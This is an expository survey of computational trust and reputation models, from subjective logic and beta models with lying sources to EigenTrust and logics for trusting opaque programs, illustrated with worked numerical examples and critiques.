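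A full probability distribution over the possible worlds could do most of this too. If there are finitely many worlds and each has positive probability, then B(X, T, φ) holds exactly when φ has probability 1 given the known data and the assumption that the trusted data are trustworthy, unless no world fits both, which leaves the conditional probability undefined. The advantage of the logic is that A can reason from this assumption without estimating any probabilities.

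In Liau's basic logic, A cannot accumulate weak evidence. If ten independent sources each report that C's van has crashed, A should probably believe it even if it would not believe any one of them alone. But the reports have no effect unless A trusts at least one of the sources on that statement. Costantini and Pitoni's *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making* defines five levels of trust, from "very low" to "very high", but these determine whether an agent may act alone, must delegate or must do nothing, not whether others should accept what it reports.

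The logics also contribute little on how an agent should come to trust a source. *Inferring Trust* (Dastani, Herzig and colleagues, 2005) criticizes Liau's logic for this. An agent that knows it has heard φ from a source but does not believe φ can conclude, by the contrapositive of the logic's central axiom, that it does not trust the source on φ. But the basic axioms give no way to derive trust, so the paper adds topics and test questions. In its example, an investor who needs to know the interest rate first asks three web services for an exchange rate that the investor already knows. If a service answers correctly, the investor trusts it on all financial information, including the interest rate.

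This is a lot of trust to base on one answer. Under the beta model, one success raises a stranger's score only to 2/3. *A Tool for Reasoning about Trust and Belief* (Hunter and Iglesias, 2024) describes software that is closer to the beta model in this respect, since trust in a reporter rises with each accurate report and falls with each inaccurate one. Either method can fail if the source earns trust in order to abuse it, as the sellers of the fake painting did on eBay. Dastani and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the web service has nothing to gain from abusing trust.

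## How much should one agent's report about another count?

In Liau's logic, A either accepts B's report or gains nothing from it. If A works with counts and probabilities, it can give the report partial weight, so that eight punctual deliveries reported by a doubtful source weigh less than eight that A saw for itself. Models differ in how much they discount such reports.

### Discounting and adding reports

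Subjective logic, Audun Jøsang's calculus of opinions, handles reports in two steps. A first discounts each report by multiplying its belief and disbelief by a weight w between 0 and 1, which reflects A's trust in the source. Whatever this removes becomes uncertainty, so a report (b, d, u) turns into

(wb, wd, 1 − wb − wd).

A then converts the discounted opinions into counts and adds them together, along with the counts from its own experience.

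Wang and Singh work through an example in which Jon wants to know how far to trust Charlie, a service provider. Alice has had eight good transactions with Charlie and two bad ones, while Bob has had one good and four bad. Jon trusts Bob much more than Alice, and uses the belief component of his opinion of each source as the weight:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Record with Charlie | (8, 2) | (1, 4) |
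| Record as an opinion | (0.42, 0.10, 0.48) | (0.08, 0.33, 0.59) |
| Jon's opinion of the source | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Discounted opinion | (0.084, 0.020, 0.896) | (0.072, 0.297, 0.631) |
| Discounted opinion as evidence | (0.429, 0.107) | (0.783, 3.13) |

For instance, Alice's belief of 0.42 becomes 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.084. The last row adds up to (1.212, 3.237), which as an opinion is (0.097, 0.256, 0.645), with a small rounding error. Charlie's expected success is 2.212/6.449, or 0.34. If Jon had pooled the two records without discounting, he would have had (9, 6) and an expected success of 0.59, so discounting reverses his view of Charlie.

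A weight of 0.2 reduces Alice's evidence by far more than four fifths. Her ten transactions count as about half of one, while Bob's five count as almost four. This is because a discounted opinion always has an uncertainty of at least 1 − w, and high uncertainty corresponds to very few observations. With Jøsang's conversion between opinions and counts, a report can never count for more than 2w/(1 − w) observations. At w = 0.5 the limit is two, however many deliveries the source claims. The limit protects A against a source that exaggerates its experience, but it also discards most of what an honest source with a long record could tell A.

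Half of Jon's opinion of Alice is uncertainty, and a weight based only on belief treats that uncertainty as if it were distrust. *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) uses expected success as the weight instead, which would raise Alice's from 0.2 to 0.45. The choice matters most for complete strangers, whose reports Jon would ignore under the belief rule but give a weight of one half under expected success. Giving strangers this much weight is risky wherever a dishonest source can easily return under a new identity.

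Adding the counts assumes that the sources observed different things. Jøsang and colleagues give the example of a jury, whose members all heard the same evidence in court. Twelve jurors who think the defendant guilty do not have twelve times the evidence of one. For cases like this, Jøsang and colleagues use a rule that amounts to averaging the counts.

### Sources that may lie

The discounting formula is reasonable, but it does not follow from the beta model. In *On Beta Models with Trust Chains*, Muller and Schweitzer ask what does follow. They keep the usual assumptions that the target, C, has a fixed success rate and that the prior on this rate is uniform. They also assign a probability that the source, B, reports its true record with C. Otherwise, B makes up a record according to some lying strategy, which may depend on what it really saw.

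Let h be the probability that B's report is honest, given A's experience of B and the content of the report. Muller and Schweitzer prove that A's belief about C's success rate should be

h × (the beta curve for the reported record) + (1 − h) × (a weighted average of the beta curves for the records B might really have).

The weights in the average depend on how B lies. If liars tend to report the opposite of what they saw, a good report from a liar is evidence of a bad courier. A also needs to estimate how many deliveries B has probably seen. In Muller and Schweitzer's example of a classroom game, a student who reports eight successes and two failures after only nine turns must be lying. A model described as free of such assumptions still makes them implicitly.

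Suppose A has checked four earlier reports from B and found three honest and one false. B now reports that C delivered all eight boxes on time, and A has no experience with C. Subjective logic writes an opinion as (belief, disbelief, uncertainty), so A's opinion of B is (0.5, 0.17, 0.33) and B's opinion of C is (0.8, 0, 0.2). Discounting B's opinion by A's belief in B gives A an opinion of C of (0.4, 0, 0.6). Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives an expected success of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70.

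For the exact model, A's probability that B is honest is 4/6 before it reads the report. Suppose that when B lies, it picks one of the nine possible records of eight deliveries at random. Under the uniform prior, the nine records are also equally likely to be true, so lies and honest reports have the same distribution and the content of this report does not affect the probability that it is honest. A lie also carries no information about C, and leaves A with the flat curve it started from. A's expected success is therefore

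2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.767.

Other lying strategies give other answers. In each row of this table, liars at least get the number of deliveries right, so A does not need to know how many deliveries B was likely to have seen:

| What B does when it lies | Probability that the report is honest | C's expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its true record anyway | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Picks a record at random | 0.67 | 0.77 |
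| Swaps successes and failures | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Always reports a perfect record | 0.18 | 0.57 |

In the last row, a liar would report a perfect record, whereas an honest source would do so only one time in nine. The report is therefore probably a lie, even though B was honest three times out of four.

Subjective logic violates the assumptions under any lying strategy that gives A a reason to discount the report. Each of its opinions corresponds to a single beta curve, and a weighted sum of beta curves is generally not a beta curve. Muller and Schweitzer conclude that their assumptions exclude subjective logic and two other models that extend the beta distribution to reports, TRAVOS and CertainTrust.

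(They state that the sum is never a beta curve unless the source always lies or always tells the truth, which is slightly too strong. If A knows nothing about B, liars swap successes and failures, and B reports a single success, the two curves are 2p and 2(1 − p). Their average is flat, and the flat line is a beta curve. This coincidence disappears once A has a good or bad experience of B, so the conclusion about subjective logic stands.)

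### Are the simpler rules good enough?

The simpler rules do well when A has a single report and no other evidence. If A discounts by expected success instead of belief, as Jøsang and colleagues do, it gets (0.533, 0, 0.467) and an expected success of 0.767, the same as the exact model with random lies. These two methods always agree in this situation if the base rate is one half. Discounting by belief gives 0.70 because A then treats B as honest only half the time. The difference between 0.70 and 0.77 is small compared with the range from 0.57 to 0.90 in the table, and A will seldom know which row applies.

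The rules do worse when A combines the report with experience that contradicts it. Suppose that A has also sent six boxes with C, and five were late. A's own record gives C an expected success of 0.25. Here are the results of adding B's report of eight punctual deliveries:

- discounting by expected success and adding the counts: 0.42
- discounting by belief and adding the counts: 0.36
- the exact model with random lies: 0.26

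In the exact model, A multiplies the curve from its own record by the curve from B's report. A courier that was late five times in six is very unlikely to have been punctual all eight times for B, so the multiplication cuts the probability that B was honest from 67 to about 2 per cent. If A instead discounts B's report and then adds it to its own record, A fixes the report's weight before comparing it with anything else, and so keeps giving weight to a report it has good reason to disbelieve.

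When the records agree, the simpler rules are too cautious. If three of A's own four boxes had arrived on time, the exact model would give 0.80, while discounting by expected success would give 0.76 and discounting by belief 0.73. With 2 to gain and 7 to lose, the threshold for handing over the box is 0.778, so A would hand it over only if it used the exact model.

The exact model is more complicated to store. With random lies, each report contributes two curves, so ten reports can produce a sum of 1,024 curves. But A can avoid this growth by recording the height of its curve at, say, a hundred values of p and multiplying point by point, which takes little computation. Choosing which lying strategy the model should assume is harder.

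Some designers noticed that simple discounting gives too much weight to reports that conflict with everything else, and added a filter to reduce that weight. For example, Jøsang and colleagues, including Muller, propose revising trust in the sources according to how much they conflict before combining their reports. Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations* that it is a mistake to discount a report because it deviates from other evidence. They agree that a deviant report is more likely to be a lie, but multiplying the curves already accounts for this, as it did for B, so a filter counts the same disagreement twice.

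Filtering also makes the result depend on the order in which reports arrive. In one of their simulations, sources rate a target from 0 to 1. After ratings of 0.04 and 0.07, the filter rejects a rating of 0.72. But if the truster has already had a good experience with the target, the filter rejects the two low ratings and accepts the high one. If the first two sources make the same mistake, which has a probability of 1/36 in their set-up, the truster then rejects accurate reports as improbable.

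Muller and colleagues then compared three trusters over 10,000 simulated choices of whether to deal with a target. One weighed every report correctly, one applied the filter and one ignored reports. The filter discarded a correct report in 15 to 20 per cent of cases, and the truster who used it earned less than the one who weighed every report correctly, but both earned much more than the one who ignored reports. A flawed rule may therefore be well worth using when the alternative is to ignore reports. The proof that reports can be weighed separately assumes that sources do not collude, although Muller and colleagues think that filtering by agreement also works badly against colluders.

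### Two doctors who disagree

Dempster–Shafer theory, which is related to subjective logic, has a method for combining conflicting reports. Wang and Singh criticise this method using an example from Lotfi Zadeh. In their version, Pete sees two doctors about a headache. Dawn gives a probability of 0.79 to meningitis, 0.20 to a brain tumour and 0.01 to neither. Ed gives 0.79 to concussion, 0.20 to a brain tumour and 0.01 to neither.

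Dempster's rule multiplies each of Dawn's numbers by each of Ed's and assigns the product to whatever the two hypotheses have in common. Meningitis and concussion have nothing in common, so the rule discards their product, 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.624. Both doctors allow for a tumour, so the rule keeps that product, 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, but it discards almost everything else. It then scales up what is left to sum to one.

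Wang and Singh report that the tumour ends up with a probability of 0.725. The exact figure depends on what the doctors mean by "neither", and none of the natural readings gives 0.725:

- If the 0.01 expresses ignorance, it is compatible with every diagnosis. The tumour gets 0.04 + 2 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.044 of a surviving total of 0.0599, or 0.735.
- If it means "something other than my two diagnoses", Dawn's 0.01 is compatible with concussion and Ed's with meningitis. The tumour gets 0.04 of 0.0559, or 0.716.
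- If both doctors have the same third illness in mind, the tumour gets 0.04 of 0.0401, or 0.998.

On every reading, the diagnosis that each doctor considered fairly unlikely comes out well ahead, which is less absurd than it looks. If the third illness is the same for both doctors, Dawn has ruled out concussion and Ed has ruled out meningitis. If both are right, a tumour is almost the only possibility left. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if all the diagnoses were equally likely at the start and the doctors' evidence is independent. The mistake is to assume that both doctors are completely reliable when about 95 per cent of the product is contradictory. Dempster's rule discards this sign of unreliability when it scales up the remainder.

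A little discounting changes the result a great deal. If Pete gives each doctor a weight of 0.9 and treats the remaining 0.1 as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the tumour 0.30, behind meningitis and concussion at 0.32 each. Discounting works here because it lets Pete allow for one of the doctors being wrong.

Wang and Singh prefer to convert each doctor's opinion about the tumour, (0.20, 0.79, 0.01), into counts and add them. They report a result of 0.21, but it should be 0.20, since adding two identical records does not change the proportions. Under their definition of certainty, Dawn's mixed opinion about meningitis corresponds to more than 80,000 observations and Ed's unanimous opinion against it to about 760, so Dawn's dominates and meningitis gets 0.79. Concussion also gets 0.79 by the same reasoning, although the two diagnoses are supposed to be exclusive. Jøsang's conversion, in which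 uncertainty depends only on the number of observations, gives consistent results of 0.40 for meningitis, 0.40 for concussion and 0.20 for the tumour.

Adding counts is also wrong for some questions. It suits a courier's success rate, where each source has seen a different sample of deliveries, but not Pete's illness, which is a single fact. Starting from even odds, if two independent tests would each make a tumour 60 per cent likely on its own, together they should make it 69 per cent likely, but adding counts would leave it at 60.

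### Learning which advisers to discount

So far we have assumed that A has a record of B's honesty. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) shows how A can use its own later experience to build a record of B's accuracy. A first estimates C's success rate from its own dealings with C, then computes the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen margin of that estimate. It asks advisers such as B only if this probability is too low.

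To judge an adviser, A divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals. B's report of (8, 0) gives C an expected success rate of 0.9, which falls in the top interval. A looks up all its past dealings with couriers whom B had placed in that interval. Suppose there were ten, and nine boxes arrived on time. A draws the beta curve for (9, 1) and measures the share of its area between 0.8 and 1. That share, 0.68, is B's accuracy for reports of this kind.

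A then moves the report towards the flat curve, which represents ignorance. It multiplies the distance between 0.9 and 0.5 by 0.68, which gives a new expected success of 0.77. It adjusts the standard deviation in the same way, from 0.09 towards the flat curve's 0.29, and gets 0.15. The beta curve with this mean and standard deviation corresponds to a record of about (3.9, 0.5), which A adds to its own. This record includes half a late delivery that B did not report, because A is no longer sure that C is as good as B reports.

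If A had no experience of B's reports, the accuracy would equal the width of the interval, 0.2, and the same report would count as only (0.7, 0.2). Teacy and colleagues adjust the standard deviation because an adviser could otherwise outweigh all the others by claiming thousands of dealings. With an accuracy of 0.68, a claimed record of (8,000, 0) counts as fewer than thirteen deliveries.

With this method, A learns to discount B's reports when they fail to predict what A experiences, whether B is lying or C gives B better service than it gives A. Muller and colleagues list TRAVOS among the models that discount reports for deviating from other agents' reports, but Teacy and colleagues reject this description, and they seem to be right. A lowers the weight of B's reports because earlier ones predicted A's experience poorly, whether or not the current one agrees with anyone else's.

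However, TRAVOS wastes information. Suppose B placed ten couriers in the top interval and nine were late. B's accuracy would be close to zero and A would ignore B, even though A has learned that couriers B praises are usually bad. A could instead use the curve for (1, 9) as its estimate for the next courier B praises. The fixed intervals also penalise some good advisers. If B gives a score of 0.82 to couriers that succeed exactly 80 per cent of the time, half the curve falls below the boundary, and B's accuracy stays near one half however long A watches.

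Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS against a version of the beta reputation system that ignores reports far from the average. Their simulated market had twenty advisers and 101 providers with success rates from 0 to 1. Lying advisers reported one minus the true expected success. Whenever some advisers were lying, TRAVOS's average error was no greater than the beta system's, and it fell as the truster gained experience of the advisers. The beta system's error did not fall, because that system learns nothing about individual advisers. With only noisy advisers, whose errors cancel out on average, the beta system was slightly more accurate until the truster had dealt with each adviser about ten times.

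When all twenty advisers lied, both systems did worse than a truster who assumed a success rate of 0.5 for everyone. When half of them lied and the truster had only ten past dealings with each, following TRAVOS was for a while worse than relying on direct experience alone, but this problem disappeared with twenty past dealings. A newcomer to a market where many advisers lie may therefore do better at first without asking for advice.

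### Other sources of information

An agent can judge a stranger by its social ties as well as by witnesses' reports. *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, by Salehi-Abari and White, describes REGRET, Sabater and Sierra's model for electronic commerce, which combines direct experience, third parties' information and social structure. If C belongs to a company whose other couriers are reliable, this counts in C's favour before A has hired C.

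Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *FIRE*, combine four sources:

- interaction trust, from the truster's own dealings
- role-based trust, from the relationship between the parties, such as having the same owner
- witness reputation, from reports that the truster collects
- certified reputation, from references that the trustee supplies

The references that C itself supplies are useful when A cannot find anyone who has used C, because C has good reason to provide them. But C also has good reason to leave out the bad ones, so A should assume that they show C at its best.

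REGRET and FIRE both compute direct trust as a weighted average of ratings and give recent ratings more weight, but they measure recency differently. In REGRET, a rating's weight is proportional to how long after the start the truster made it, so a gap of ten days matters less as the system ages. A rating from day 20 has twice the weight of one from day 10, but a rating from day 1,010 has only 1 per cent more weight than one from day 1,000. FIRE uses the weight e^(−age/λ), so a gap of ten days always has the same effect. With λ = 10 days, the older rating has 37 per cent of the weight of the newer one.

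### One score for everybody

In all these models, A forms its own view of C, whereas EigenTrust computes a single score for each agent from everyone's experience. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, introduced the method for file-sharing networks in which some members were distributing fake files. Each member, or peer, rates every other peer by subtracting the number of bad downloads it received from that peer from the number of good ones. It then replaces negative ratings with zero and divides each rating by the total. Each peer's ratings therefore add up to one, so a peer cannot gain influence by giving enormous ratings.

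Suppose there are three peers. X has a balance of 3 with Y and 1 with Z, so it gives them 0.75 and 0.25 of its trust. Y has a balance of 2 with each of the others and gives each 0.5. Z has a balance of 4 with X and −1 with Y, so it gives everything to X. A peer's new score is the sum of what it receives, with each rater's share weighted by the rater's own current score:

- X = 0.5Y + Z
- Y = 0.75X
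- Z = 0.25X + 0.5Y

Starting from equal scores, the calculation proceeds as follows:

| Round | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 0.422 | 0.328 | 0.250 |
| Limit | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |

After one round, a peer's score reflects the opinions of its direct raters. After two, it also reflects what others think of those raters, and so on. In the limit, the scores form an eigenvector of the matrix of ratings, which gives the algorithm its name. Each score is also the share of time a visitor would spend with that peer if the visitor kept moving from one peer to another with probabilities equal to the ratings.

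Such a visitor can get stuck among peers that rate only each other. Suppose that two more peers, V and W, do this, and that Y, which once got a good file from V, now gives V a fifth of its trust. Trust passes from Y to V and never returns, so V and W eventually hold all of it. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues choose a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers and first users. In each round, every peer keeps a fraction 1 − a of the score it would otherwise get, and the pre-trusted peers share the remaining fraction a of the total. If X is pre-trusted and a = 0.2, V and W together end up with 19 per cent of the trust.

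Pre-trusted peers also receive the trust of any peer that has had no good experience with anyone, and they ensure that the calculation converges. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, it converged in fewer than ten rounds. Kamvar and colleagues found that the system greatly reduced fake downloads even when up to 70 per cent of the peers colluded against it. But the algorithm cannot identify which peers to pre-trust, and if a pre-trusted peer joins the attackers, it passes trust to them in every round.

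EigenTrust assumes that peers who provide good files also give honest ratings. A peer could build up a high score by sharing real files and then use it to recommend an accomplice. Muller and Schweitzer likewise give each agent a single rate for both dealing well and reporting honestly. Keeping separate records of an agent's dealings and its reports, as A did for B, avoids this assumption but requires more evidence.

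Dividing by the total also removes information that A would need to decide. Z gives Y a score of zero after a bad experience, but would have given it the same score if they had never met. The scores sum to one across the network, so each peer in a network of 1,000 equally excellent peers would score 0.001, and X's 0.421 does not mean that X provides a good file 42 per cent of the time. A peer can therefore use the scores to choose between two sources of a file, but cannot put them into the expected-utility rule to decide whether either is good enough.

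## How can a system be trusted when its workings are hidden?

A can learn what C has done from its record with C and from other agents' reports, but not how C's program works. C's owners keep the program secret, and A might not understand it even if they published it. A group of logicians centred on Milan has tried to define what a truster like A lacks and to work out what it can still conclude from tests.

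### What the truster fails to know

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know all the relevant elements of the process at that time. C's program could be transparent to its programmers but opaque to A, and it could become opaque to the programmers too after a month of learning from traffic data.

This definition leaves open which elements are relevant and what it takes to know them. In *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022) take an algorithm to have an input, a procedure and an output, and call it opaque to anyone who lacks a justification for at least one of them. Their example is a neural network that recognises faces. Its user may not know which photographs the designers trained it on, or may not understand the operations in its hidden layers. Or the network may report that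 two photographs show different people when she knows they show the same person.

Their logic represents a piece of evidence as the set of possible worlds that it leaves open. An agent's justifications then amount to the following:

- She knows the input if it is present in every world she considers possible.
- She has evidence for the procedure if it is present in all the worlds left open by at least one piece of evidence.
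- She believes the output if it is true in every world that remains when she combines as much of her evidence as is consistent.

One of their models fits the courier. It has four worlds, and A's one useful piece of evidence excludes the fourth. C has the same list of orders in all four worlds, so A knows the input. C follows its published dispatch rule in the first three, so A has evidence for the procedure. The box arrives by noon in every world except the third. Since A cannot exclude the third world, it does not believe the output, and C is opaque to A. A traffic report that excluded the third world would make C transparent.

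But A lacked information about the traffic here, not about C's workings. The condition on outputs can also make C count as opaque because A understands it well. If A read every line of C's program and found a bug that made it predict impossible arrival times, A would disbelieve the output, and C would then be opaque to A. It seems better to treat disbelief in an output as a reason not to use it, and to use "opacity" only for the input and the procedure.

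*A logical approach to algorithmic opacity* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2023) adapts the definition to classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. In its example, a program determines whether a photograph shows a dog by checking the shapes of the head and nose and the length of the whiskers. A user submits a photograph of a cat whose head is shaped like a dog's. The program is opaque to her if she is convinced that no cat's head could have that shape, if she has no evidence of how the program would classify some other animal, such as a wolf, or if it classifies the cat as a dog and she disbelieves the result.

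In this version, the user has a justification for the input as long as she doesn't rule out the way the photograph actually matches the features, and one for the output as long as she doesn't disbelieve the output. A user who has never heard of the features rules nothing out, so she meets both conditions through ignorance. The condition on the procedure is much harder to meet, because she needs evidence of how the program handles every possible input. Hardly anyone has this for a large neural network, so a truster usually has to do without full transparency.

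### Comparing a hidden program with a known standard

A truster that cannot inspect a program may still be able to run it and count the results. D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2022), in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, present a calculus for reasoning about such counts, called TPTND. Two of its forms of statement matter most here:

- x : αₐ means that the variable x has the value α with theoretical probability a.
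- uₙ : α_f means that n runs of the program u produced the output α with frequency f.

The assumptions behind a statement go to the left of the symbol ⊢. Let Γ be a transparent distribution that describes how the program is meant to behave, and Δ the distribution it actually follows. Δ can be completely unknown, in which case the calculus assigns each output the whole interval from 0 to 1. The rule for trust is:

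A system whose workings are hidden can be trusted to produce an output α if the frequency of α over n runs is close enough to its expected probability. The allowed difference, ε(n), depends on the number of runs. Formally, if Γ ⊢ x : αₐ and Δ ⊢ uₙ : α_f and |a − f| ≤ ε(n), then Γ, Δ ⊢ Trust(uₙ : α_f), where a is the expected probability of α under the assumptions Γ, and f is its observed frequency in n runs of the system u under the assumptions Δ.

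The rule for Untrust is the same except that |a − f| is greater than ε(n). This differs from Marsh's untrust, which lies between trust and distrust. The designer chooses the threshold ε(n), which depends on the number of runs, to suit the application. D'Asaro and colleagues' examples use an exact 95 per cent confidence interval around the observed frequency, and trust the program if the interval contains the intended probability. The interval contains every probability that gives at least a 2.5 per cent chance of a count as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5 per cent chance of a count as low or lower.

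Suppose a gambler wants to know whether an unfamiliar die is fair. Five of the first ten throws are fives. The interval for the probability of a five is [0.19, 0.81], which does not contain 1/6, so the gambler derives Untrust. A fair die would show at least that many fives only about 1.5 per cent of the time. The next twenty throws include three fives, for a total of 8 in 30. The interval is now [0.12, 0.46], which contains 1/6, so the gambler derives Trust. A fair die would show at least eight fives about 11 per cent of the time.

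This test covers only how often the die shows a five. A die that showed a five on one-sixth of its rolls and a one on all the others would also pass, so the gambler has to test the other faces too.

The calculus adds rules for combining results, such as multiplying the probabilities of independent outputs. D'Asaro and colleagues describe a derivation as a certificate, and anyone who accepts the counts can check it line by line. But the rules for drawing conclusions from a verdict are flawed. Under these rules, Untrust implies that the true probability differs from the intended one by more than ε(n). For ten throws, the threshold is 0.31, half the width of the interval, so the die's probability of showing five would have to be above 0.48. That excludes 0.4, although a die with that probability shows exactly five fives in ten throws one time in five. It also allows a probability of 1, which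 the five throws that showed other numbers rule out. The inferred range should be centred on the observed frequency, not on the intended probability.

### Screening job applicants

D'Asaro and colleagues apply the rule to a closed-source program that shortlists CVs. To test it for gender bias, they compare the proportion of women it shortlists with the proportion in the Italian population. For a shortlist of ten, they derive Untrust if it has fewer than two women or more than nine. For a shortlist of 30, they derive Untrust if it has fewer than ten women or more than 21, so a shortlist of 30 with seven women results in Untrust.

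The upper limit for ten seems wrong. If nine of ten are women, the exact interval is about [0.55, 1.00], which excludes 0.51, roughly the female share of the population. Nine should therefore also fail. The limits for 30 are correct.

The verdict depends heavily on the sample size. A sample with two women in ten passes, while one with seven in 30 fails, even though its proportion of women is higher. This is reasonable up to a point, because a small sample is more likely to be lopsided by chance. The verdict also depends on the population chosen for comparison. A sample with three women in ten passes when compared with the Italian population, but fails if the relevant population is 70 per cent female.

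### Trust from too little evidence

A small sample produces a wide interval, which is likely to contain the intended probability. After one throw, the exact interval is [0.025, 1] if the die shows five and [0, 0.975] if it does not. Both contain 1/6, so every die is trusted. A die with a five on every face is still trusted after two throws but not after three. A die with no five is trusted for the first twenty throws.

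The rule treats a failure to find a discrepancy as grounds for trust. It has only two outcomes, so a truster with almost no evidence cannot suspend judgement, even though measures of certainty were designed to represent this case. The problem is partly due to the choice of ε(n), which D'Asaro and colleagues leave open, but any threshold that allows generously for chance in small samples will have the same effect.

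Large samples cause the opposite problem. A die that shows five 17 per cent of the time is good enough for most games, but it would almost certainly fail a test of fairness after a million throws.

A better rule starts with a tolerance, the largest departure from the intended probability that the truster can accept. The truster then trusts the program if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, distrusts it if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise has no view. With a tolerance of 0.05 either side of 1/6, the interval has to fit between 0.117 and 0.217:

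| Fives | Exact 95% interval | Rule of D'Asaro and colleagues | Tolerance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | 0.03 to 1 | Trust | No view |
| 5 in 10 | 0.19 to 0.81 | Untrust | No view |
| 8 in 30 | 0.12 to 0.46 | Trust | No view |
| 15 in 30 | 0.31 to 0.69 | Untrust | Distrust |
| 50 in 300 | 0.13 to 0.21 | Trust | Trust |
| 170,000 in 1,000,000 | 0.169 to 0.171 | Untrust | Trust |

The tolerance rule needs far more evidence. A fair die needs about 750 throws to have a 90% chance of passing. For the CV program, with a tolerance of 0.1, a shortlist would need more than a hundred names to pass, even if it matched the population almost perfectly. Collecting that much evidence is easy if the truster can run the program on stored CVs, but not if each run is a real delivery of blood samples.

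The truster should also decide in advance how many runs to make. In the die example, the gambler got an unfavourable verdict, went on throwing and got a favourable one. A seller who could choose when to stop would stop at a favourable verdict. Even a fair die will sooner or later fail if someone checks the interval after every throw. Even if the number of throws is fixed in advance, the probability that a fair die fails with a 95 per cent interval stays close to 5 per cent however large the sample. D'Asaro and colleagues write that a larger sample can make the probability of a wrong verdict as small as one likes, but this is true only of the probability that a biased die passes.

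TPTND also includes rules for Bayesian updating, which can keep several hypotheses open and give each a probability. In one example, a bag contains two fair coins, one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time and two that land heads 90 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin and gets two heads in three tosses. The probability that the coin is fair rises from 0.40 to 0.46, while the probabilities that it is an 80 per cent coin or a 90 per cent coin become 0.24 and 0.30. Applied to the same three tosses, the trust rule would give a verdict of "trust" for all three hypotheses. If A is deciding whether to rely on a program, it can use the Bayesian probabilities in the expected-utility rule, but not three verdicts of "trust".

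### Who chooses the standard?

D'Asaro and colleagues describe a coin that lands heads once in ten tosses. It is not trusted as a fair coin, because the interval for its probability of heads, [0.0025, 0.445], excludes 0.5, but it is trusted if the intended probability is 0.3. The interval always contains the observed frequency, so anyone who picks the intended distribution after the test can find one that the program meets. The truster should therefore choose the distribution before testing, and a certificate of trust means little unless it names that distribution.

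Choosing which population to compare a program's results with may require a moral or legal judgement. Suppose 20 per cent of applicants for a job are women, and a program that ignores gender shortlists 30 people, six of them women. The program passes a bias test that compares the shortlist with the applicants, but fails one that compares it with the general population. An employer accused of bias would prefer the first test, while a campaigner who thinks the advertisement put women off would prefer the second. Neither test shows whether the program picked the right people, and a program that shortlisted CVs at random would probably pass the first.

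For many tasks, it is also a mistake to penalise a system for doing better than advertised. If C's owners advertise that 80 per cent of deliveries are punctual and A sees twenty punctual deliveries out of twenty, the interval is [0.83, 1]. The rule then gives Untrust, because 0.8 lies below the interval. For such tasks, A only needs the lower end of the interval to be high enough.

### When use differs from testing

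TPTND assumes that a program's runs are independent and have the same output probabilities. D'Asaro and colleagues use this assumption to prove that the observed frequency of an output approaches its expected probability as the number of runs grows. But the result only helps a truster who will use the program under the conditions in which it was tested.

Suppose C is punctual 95 per cent of the time in weeks when an inspector is checking and 60 per cent of the time otherwise. If A tests C only in inspected weeks, the measured rate will approach 95 per cent as A runs more tests. But if the inspector comes one week in ten, C will be punctual only about 64 per cent of the time over the year. A could avoid this overestimate by drawing its test deliveries at random from the whole year. It would also have to test again after each update.

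Genco's *A Strongly Normalising System of Dependent Types* develops a programming language in which outputs need not have fixed probabilities. Transparent programs show their random choices explicitly. For example, a term can evaluate to t with probability p and to s otherwise, so anyone who reads it can calculate how it will behave. An opaque program is an "oracle", a constant with no visible structure, whose output is a function of the entire expression containing it. An oracle called several times can therefore give answers that depend on all the calls together, which lets the system imitate a program that learns. The main theorem is that every program the type system accepts eventually stops, whatever choices it makes.

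This language can describe the courier that performs well only under inspection as an oracle whose answer depends on whether an inspector appears in the surrounding expression. However, its definition of trustworthiness does not account for this dependence. A program is trustworthy if each output it ought to produce has an actual probability within some threshold of the intended one. To find the actual probability for an oracle, the system runs many copies side by side and takes the share of runs with that output. These copies together form a surrounding expression, so the oracle may behave differently there than in use.

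The definition also does not account for the number of runs. If a coin lands heads once in two tosses, the system assigns heads a probability of exactly 1/2, and the coin passes as fair under any threshold. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time would still land heads exactly once in 18 per cent of two-toss tests. TPTND handles this better because its threshold can at least depend on the sample size.

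### Knowing that a justification exists

A truster may have good reason to trust one program without trusting an identical program under another name. *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (Genco, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who organises both far-left political gatherings and literary tea parties. She needs software that shows each advertisement to the right people, because she does not want her tea-party guests to learn about her politics. She has long used one social network's advertising service with excellent results. Another network's service runs on the same software, but she does not know this and so does not trust it. She tests a third network's service until she is convinced that it is the same program as the first, and then she trusts it too.

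In the logic, the formula j : φ means that j is a justification for φ. An agent trusts a program with a task if the agent knows that some j justifies the claim that the program does the task well. The formula for trust leaves j out, so the agent need not know what the justification is. This suits opaque programs. For example, a hospital could trust a courier's program because of an audit whose details it has never seen. But if the courier then changed the program, the hospital could not tell whether the audit still applied.

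Most logics would let Alice transfer her trust automatically from one program to another if the two were provably identical. Genco prevents this by dropping the rule that every theorem has a justification. A proof that the two programs are the same does not help Alice if she has never seen it.

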